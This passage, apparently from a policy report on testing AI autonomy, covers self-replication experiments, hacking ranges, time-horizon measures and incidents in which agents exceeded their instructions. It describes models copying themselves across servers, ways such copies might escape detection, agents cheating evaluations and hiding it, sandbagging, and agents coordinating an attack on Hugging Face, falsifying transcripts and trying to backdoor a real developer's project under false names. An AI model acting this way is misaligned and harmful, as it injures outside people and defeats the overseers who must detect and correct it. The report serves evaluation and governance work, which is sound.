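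Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that fits on a single data-centre processor, copied itself, matching GPT-5.4's rate of 33 per cent. Air and colleagues then started it on a rented machine in Canada, with one prompt and no further human help. It broke into a server in the US and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth machine, in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue.

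As models became better at replicating themselves, some developers gave this ability less weight in their own safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger a particular level of safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. This may be reasonable, since a model could do serious damage without copying itself, but it leaves governments more dependent on their own tests.

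In June 2026 an academic paper described a working AI worm, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Its creators ran it on an isolated network and withheld some details to prevent misuse. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported on Anthropic's experiments with cheap household devices in several set-ups.

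In the first experiment, 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran Gemma 4, one of Google's small open models. They produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about one every two and a half seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In another experiment, the small model Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When copies of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for their successors, their success rate at this task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones.

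Zhou and Freeman tested the whole sequence on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with a maintenance port that required no password. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware explains that GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each machine instead of copying itself. The small models could do many of the steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

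An AI agent can now carry out the full sequence of self-replication, including the break-in, on servers that researchers have set up with a simple flaw. At least one model that anyone can download can do this repeatedly with its own weights. Centrum.cz notes that Anthropic acknowledges it has not shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices in ordinary use. AISI judged that models released up to October 2025 would probably fail in real conditions. That was fair at the time, but I would not extend it to the models of late 2026.

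### Whether copies could survive ordinary defences

Security specialists have doubted that such results would carry over to defended networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly thought even medium monitoring might make the outcome far less alarming, because an intruder that sends 100 gigabytes across a company's network each time it takes over a machine is very easy to notice.

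Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets each had one easy flaw, lacked intrusion detection and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. Outside the test, an agent would have to find servers that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. The researchers consider this search the likely main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

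Air and colleagues reply that the replication would be hard to detect. Companies that work with AI routinely transfer large model files, and the agents used several different methods, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. Each replication also took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to figures the paper cites from the security firm Mandiant.

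The time to detection matters because a population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 per cent of its attempts at the third machine in a chain. At that rate a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one successor, which would take roughly 8 to 17 hours if failures took as long as successes. A copy that lasted 10 days could therefore leave many successors. But it would need hundreds of suitable targets, and it might be detected sooner if it moved 100 gigabytes at a time.

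Household devices are a different problem because hardly anyone monitors a television box. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's test programs had explicit orders to spread and that the researchers had deliberately left the machines open. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Some cheap boxes leave the factory with that same port open, which weakens Kurtzer's point about the machines. Centrum.cz says Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), exploited boxes of this kind. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts the botnet's size at more than 1.8 million Android devices.

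These devices have little computing power. Anthropic estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, but would have no more combined computing power than about 40 H100s, a processor common in data centres. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues quote, 40 H100s would cost about $100 to $160 an hour in total. A criminal who wanted only computing power would do better to rent it, but the attraction of a household botnet would be that nobody could turn it off from one place.

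Such a network would also grow slowly. Setting up a model on the weak hardware took 28 to 150 hours, depending on the model's size, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. Defenders have removed infections at a similar pace. Internet providers fought Mirai, a 2016 botnet of routers and cameras, by cutting infected customers off from most of the internet until they had cleaned their devices. This method removed 92 per cent of infections in 14 days, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). At a steady rate, infections would halve about every four days. If cleaned devices stayed clean, a replicator that doubled every three days would outgrow such a clean-up, while one that doubled every six would shrink.

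Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts that they will take the form Anthropic describes. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bailey suggests that a real AI botnet would more likely put a small coordinating program on each device and take its instructions from elsewhere in the network. This would avoid most of the large transfers that O'Reilly expects to give an intruder away. If the instructions came from only a few machines, defenders might be able to attack those machines. Bailey thinks the right response consists largely of familiar measures: patches, good passwords and isolated networks. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Engadget that the time to be really worried would have been around summer 2027, a little later than Anthropic's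 projection.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. At present, most devices on which a copy could go unnoticed are too weak to run a model that can replicate reliably, and the servers that could run one are more likely to be monitored. If small models improve, more of the weaker devices could run one that replicates reliably, even if defences stay the same. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, refers to this trend when he warns that the world is "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

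Kurtzer's other objection, that the programs were instructed to spread, matters less for misuse, since a criminal would give the same instructions. It matters a good deal for whether AI systems would replicate uninstructed, and the evidence on that is mixed. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* introduced a related test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service that an agent is supposed to maintain. An agent might copy itself in that situation to keep the service running rather than to escape.

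### What simulated services leave untested

RepliBench's simulated cloud provider can check an email address and a phone number. A real provider may also monitor the account after opening it, and may query a payment or suspend a customer whose servers show unusual activity. Passing the sign-up test shows that an agent can open an account, but the test does not measure whether the agent could keep it for six months.

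The simulated identity check could overstate or understate an agent's ability to open a real account. A real bank might ask for live video, compare the document with other records or pass a doubtful case to an employee, any of which could stop an agent that had fooled AISI's simple system. But there are many banks, exchanges and server companies, and an agent needs only one careless firm. It could also pay or deceive a person into opening an account for it, which a test of forged documents does not cover. The failures of April 2025 therefore showed that models could not forge their way past one particular check, but did not rule out their getting an account some other way.

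Sandboxes also leave out interactions between services. A payment that looks suspicious to the simulated bank has no effect on the simulated cloud account. In the real world, a frozen payment could leave a server bill unpaid and shut down every copy of the agent that depended on that server. If the agent had spread its money across several wallets, it might lose only one machine.

AISI named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future research, and has been developing ControlArena, which simulates the inside of an AI laboratory. ControlArena should help test whether a model can steal weights, but it will not reproduce a bank's fraud department. Testing against real firms would involve forged documents and false accounts, so evaluators would need the firms' consent and probably a regulator's as well. A government is better placed than a private laboratory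 to arrange this. It could run the test without warning the staff who handle suspicious accounts, and measure how long they took to close a false one.

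## Tests of long tasks and of hacking skill

An agent that could copy itself would still have to stay on track through long tasks, and it would probably have to break into some of the computers it needed. Evaluators use a measure called the time horizon to estimate how long a task a model can complete, and they test hacking on cyber ranges. By late 2026, the best models could complete most of the tasks in each kind of test.

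### How evaluators measure a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure developed at METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or work on it for a day and fail.

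The evaluators time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and find the length at which it crosses 50 per cent. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

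Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks at each of three lengths and solves 16 of the one-hour tasks, 10 of the four-hour tasks and 4 of the sixteen-hour tasks. With h at 4 hours and k at 1, the formula gives exactly these rates (80, 50 and 20 per cent), so the horizon is four hours. The same curve gives a horizon of one hour at 80 per cent reliability and less than two and a half minutes at 99 per cent. The four-hour figure is therefore of little use to an operator who wants a task done properly at the first attempt.

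Now suppose a better model solves all 60 tasks. Its horizon could be 100 hours or 1,000, because the results do not show where success begins to fall. Evaluators can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if they have tasks that it fails.

### Models that outrun the tasks

METR has been running short of such tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, METR said only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. At 80 per cent reliability, the Mythos Preview figure was under four hours, still short enough for METR's tasks to measure.

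Only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model also exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, so its time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

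Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats figures from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year. The new tasks have raised the ceiling on what the tests can measure, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the times people would need for them as estimates. If those estimates were double the true times, the measured horizon would also be about double.

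AISI calculates a separate horizon for hacking, at 80 per cent reliability. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under those conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025 the institute estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

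Some critics think the measure was never very useful. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are contrived. METR has listed some ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that on real work inside OpenAI, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's update included tasks that need judgement, and models did poorly on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

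These objections matter more for some of an agent's tasks than for others. Much of what an agent must do to keep running is easy to check, since a server either responds or does not. Horizons are probably a fair guide to such work, but they are a poor guide to how an agent would fare against people trying to stop it, or after a mistake it could not undo.

### How AISI runs a cyber range

AISI's early hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a string of text hidden in a flawed system. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A real intruder has to combine many such steps across a network.

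The Last Ones, a test range that AISI built, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts on a computer loaded with standard hacking tools and already has access to the network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. Its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. It has to map the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

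*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so a run that falls short still gets partial credit. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long for the model to read. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

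AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. The model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May and also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| AISI's report | Model | Range | Complete successes |
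|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
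| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the improvement from three to six could be luck. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer, because a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of winning all 12 runs.

### Zero Energy and the conditions that made it easier

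AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with SpecterOps, a US security company. The range imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows systems for its offices, management and research. The goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator, and the builders planted no route to it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

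Both Astra models found one. They received only the objective, then formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

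AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was badly wrong, and this is one of the few public cases in which outsiders can compare evaluators' forecasts with what happened. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November but did not publish until 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI had released the model.

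Several conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The range had software that blocks suspicious programs, but no security team to notice or respond to an intrusion. AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

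The most serious flaw was an error in a router's settings, which AISI's own checks had missed. It let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no passwords, but in effect began inside the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from within, but weak evidence that they can get into one.

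Other conditions may have made the task harder. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models could not look anything up. The internet was on in the July 2026 range test in which agents reached real people. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

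### What CAISSI and the international network have tested

CAISI began publishing work on hacking when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In December 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI. US AISI (2024) ran o1 as an agent on Cybench, a public set of problems from hacking competitions, and reviewed transcripts of the attempts. These capture-the-flag problems tested separate skills, not a whole attack.

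In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models, according to AISI. The result helps CAISI track international competition, but it is less useful for judging autonomy, because a model can trail the leaders and still attack a weakly defended network.

In July 2025, the international network of institutes ran a joint exercise to improve methods of testing agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. When the network met in Seoul a year later, it was still working out best practice. For now, a government that receives another institute's result has to ask how the test was run before relying on it.

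### Weak elicitation

Models can perform much better when evaluators allow them more computing. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times what AISI allows when it calculates time horizons. Recent models gain the most from a bigger budget, so a fixed low limit understates their abilities more than those of older models and makes AI progress look slower than it is.

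Evaluators respond by raising the token budget, improving the agent's tools and plotting progress against tokens used. If the curve flattens, more computing probably would not help. This works well for showing that a model can do something and less well for showing that it cannot. Mythos Preview's curve had not flattened when the tokens ran out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that better software, larger budgets or a human helper could all improve on them.

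Elicitation also takes time, which evaluators may not have before a release. When AISI tested open-weight models in 2026, it made no special effort to elicit their best performance, and acknowledges that it probably underestimated them slightly. A criminal who had downloaded one could keep improving the set-up for months.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested might deliberately underperform or behave better than it would elsewhere. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

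Evaluators therefore look in the model's writing for signs that it has recognized the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a check made before OpenAI released GPT-5 that year. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers made METR more confident. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for this kind of check, since only the developer can supply the model's full reasoning.

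AISI's work on cheating suggests how far such checks can be trusted. AISI used an AI monitor to search records of its hacking tests for actions that broke the rules, such as attacking the test software to get the answer. Every model had tried to cheat, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

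AISI's staff also read the transcripts by hand and believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their published results. That is plausible, because cheating requires actions that the transcripts record. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because a model that deliberately ignores a flaw can leave the same record as one that missed it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, and said it would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

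### Undefended ranges and defended networks

On most ranges, an agent faces no consequences for setting off an alarm. A real security team might cut off the machine the agent was using and change the passwords it had stolen.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over two undefended simulated networks. The agents tested in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) faced some defences. They entered honeypots, decoy systems that reveal an intruder, and left warning signs for defenders to find. Both studies predate the Astra models, but stealth may have improved less than other skills. Irregular, a security company that also works with AISI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51 per cent.

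Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's report of success against a hardened network. The two targets may have differed, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy's router gave the models a head start. To compare such results, readers need to know which defences were switched on in each test.

AISI plans to fix the router and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It has also said it will build ranges with active monitoring and live incident response. These should narrow the gap, although a simulated security team may be more alert than a real one late at night. Testing on live systems avoids that problem. When AISI tested several models on its own research platform, one used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach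 other people's data. Engineers who knew the platform thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Haigh says Zero Energy is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody reacts in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a day, while Mandiant reports a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. An agent that is fairly easy to detect could therefore take control of many organisations' networks before anyone looked at the alerts.

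### How a result becomes a risk rating

OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, include High and Critical thresholds for hacking ability. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

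OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased, because the model's early results were so strong. It now rates both Astra models Critical. Treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise is sensible when the tests show only the minimum it can do, but it means that a model can be rated Critical without having demonstrated everything in the definition.

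AISI thinks its results support the rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The results bear mainly on the second route, since the models were given only an objective and worked out their own methods. They don't match that route perfectly, because the attacks began inside the network and the target was a simulation. Zero Energy provides little evidence on the first route, which concerns real critical systems.

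This kind of rating describes what a model could do with its safeguards off. To judge the risk from the released product, OpenAI also has to estimate how often the safeguards would fail. It reports that, in tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so the risk depends heavily on whether OpenAI notices a user who keeps trying.

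Refusal rates are also weak evidence of what an agent might do without being told to. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model with the same hacking score that stayed within its instructions would pose much less autonomy risk, so a government needs to measure both hacking skill and how often a model exceeds its instructions.

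The NCSC has to judge the risk to the country, which depends on the state of British networks as well as on the models. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks unaided. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models in hacking by four to six months, so he expects them to reach comparable ability during 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards will not help against them.

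## Incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions

Tests show what a model can do when asked, but in several incidents disclosed since late 2025, agents did harmful things that nobody had asked for. These incidents establish that such behavior happens, but not how often. For a government, the useful details are what task the agent had, who noticed the problem, how long that took, and when the authorities found out.

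### ROME and the diverted processors

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a model for programming and similar work, to act as an agent. ROME's technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes an episode during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and learns from the results. The agent worked in sandboxes, and none of its prompts mentioned cryptocurrency.

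Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from servers used to train an AI agent. They included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with times when the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted processors from training to mining, and in one case had opened a remote-access connection to a machine outside the company's cloud.

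The harm fell mainly on the developers, who lost computing power and faced higher costs and possible legal trouble. Their account gives no date for the episode and no value for any coins mined, and does not mention telling any authority. A government would probably have learned of it from the paper, in December 2025. An ordinary firewall revealed the behaviour during training, though the team's measures of training progress gave no sign of it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* incorrectly reported that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage".

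ROME's developers describe the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools. That may be right, but they built many of the agent's programming tasks from public code, drawing on more than 20,000 repositories. If a file in one of those repositories had contained a hidden instruction to mine, the episode would count as a hijacking. The developers ruled out the prompts as a cause but do not discuss this possibility. They also do not say who would have received the coins, so the case is weak evidence that an agent would try to pay for its own operation.

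### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden flag as proof. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.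 Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack began on 11 July and wound down the next day, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper on the benchmark and inferred that an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify them. Instead, they organised large projects to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so submitting the flags would have worked. Their reasoning shows that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

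The agents also divided the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. Stopping one agent, or even the main organiser, might therefore have left most of the operation running.

Such an operation is also difficult to reconstruct. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had falsified passages, making it look as if it had run a different command. The falsifications were small, but investigators rely on these records. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

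OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The attack on Hugging Face had begun ten days earlier. The outside investigation is much more informative about the agents than about the company. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. A government would want to examine both to find out how quickly the company had noticed the attack and whom it had told.

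### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

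This incident was small compared with the Hugging Face attack, but the notification failed badly. It took about three months, and the operator may have been slow either to notice what its agent had done or to report it. Better monitoring would help in the first case and a legal deadline in the second. Either way, the portal's owner could not ask during those months what the agent had read or whether other agents had found the same way in. By September, some of the records needed to answer these questions may have been deleted, since many organisations keep access logs for only a limited time.

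### AISI's test of 25 to 28 July

A month after the Medicare breach, the British government had its own incident while AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) explains that the agents started inside the network in one version and had to get into it themselves in the other. Neither version required internet access, but AISI left it on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

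In the worst run, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 searched the public internet for anything connected with the exercise and found two software developers who had nothing to do with it. It inferred from a few coincidences that malicious code in one developer's project would eventually reach the simulated network. It then spent 34 hours trying to get such code accepted into the project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent invented a second person to vouch for the code and contacted both developers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and tried again with a new version.

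Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, gave the warning, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The project's maintainer refused the code. An outsider had therefore recognised the attack while AISI's agent was still running.

AISI's own alert came on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so detection could have taken up to three days.

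The AI Security Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, although parts of the incident came close to causing it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. According to Pignati, the agent looked around, considered going further, and then decided that the environment was not its intended target. A less careful person might have run the code on an ordinary computer. The incident also took up the time of several people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

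AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the same day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, before publishing its report on 4 August. In contrast to the Australian case, the British government found out within hours because its own institute was running the agent, not because of British reporting rules.

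### The rates by model

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Its figures allow a rough rate for each of the two models involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

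The number of actions is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because most of the actions came from the one long run that targeted the developers. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run also included many actions. iTnews reports that the agent registered accounts with six internet services and used them to prepare an attack on the simulated network from outside, which failed because of a technical error. Counting runs avoids giving extra weight to an agent whose behaviour the investigators happened to divide into many parts.

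Even the share of runs does not measure how often a publicly available product would fail. AISI asked the agents to hack something, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work. An office worker who asks a filtered model to tidy a spreadsheet is using it under very different conditions, and these figures do not show how to estimate the failure rate there.

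Comparing the two models is also risky. The Hacker News notes that AISI does not present the split as a comparison and has not established that both models faced the same conditions. If one model had more attempts at the harder range, or more attempts with a faulty prompt, that would explain part of the difference between 21 and 3 per cent.

The runs also affected one another. One Mythos 5 agent created a GitHub account and left the login details in a public place. Agents in other runs found them and used the account. Some thought it belonged to a competitor in the same exercise, and others recognised that it belonged to another copy of themselves. One agent wrote rules for sharing the account, asking the others not to use up its quota and to post any solutions where later agents could find them.

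If all 43 runs had been independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos 5's true rate would be about 10 to 36 per cent. But if four of the nine runs that went wrong did so only because the agents found what an earlier agent had left behind, the rate for runs that started clean would be 5 in 39, or about 13 per cent. A shared account may also make misbehaviour more likely wherever many agents run at once, in which case the overall rate of 9 in 43, or about 21 per cent, would be more relevant to an operator running thousands of agents. AISI's totals are not enough to determine which rate is more relevant.

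Anthropic found a much lower rate when it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. That is about one run in 23,500, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 at AISI. The two rates don't contradict each other, because they cover different runs and count different things. Anthropic used an AI agent to look for actual break-ins across many models and tasks, while AISI counted attempts and had staff review all 122 runs.

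### What AISI thinks went wrong

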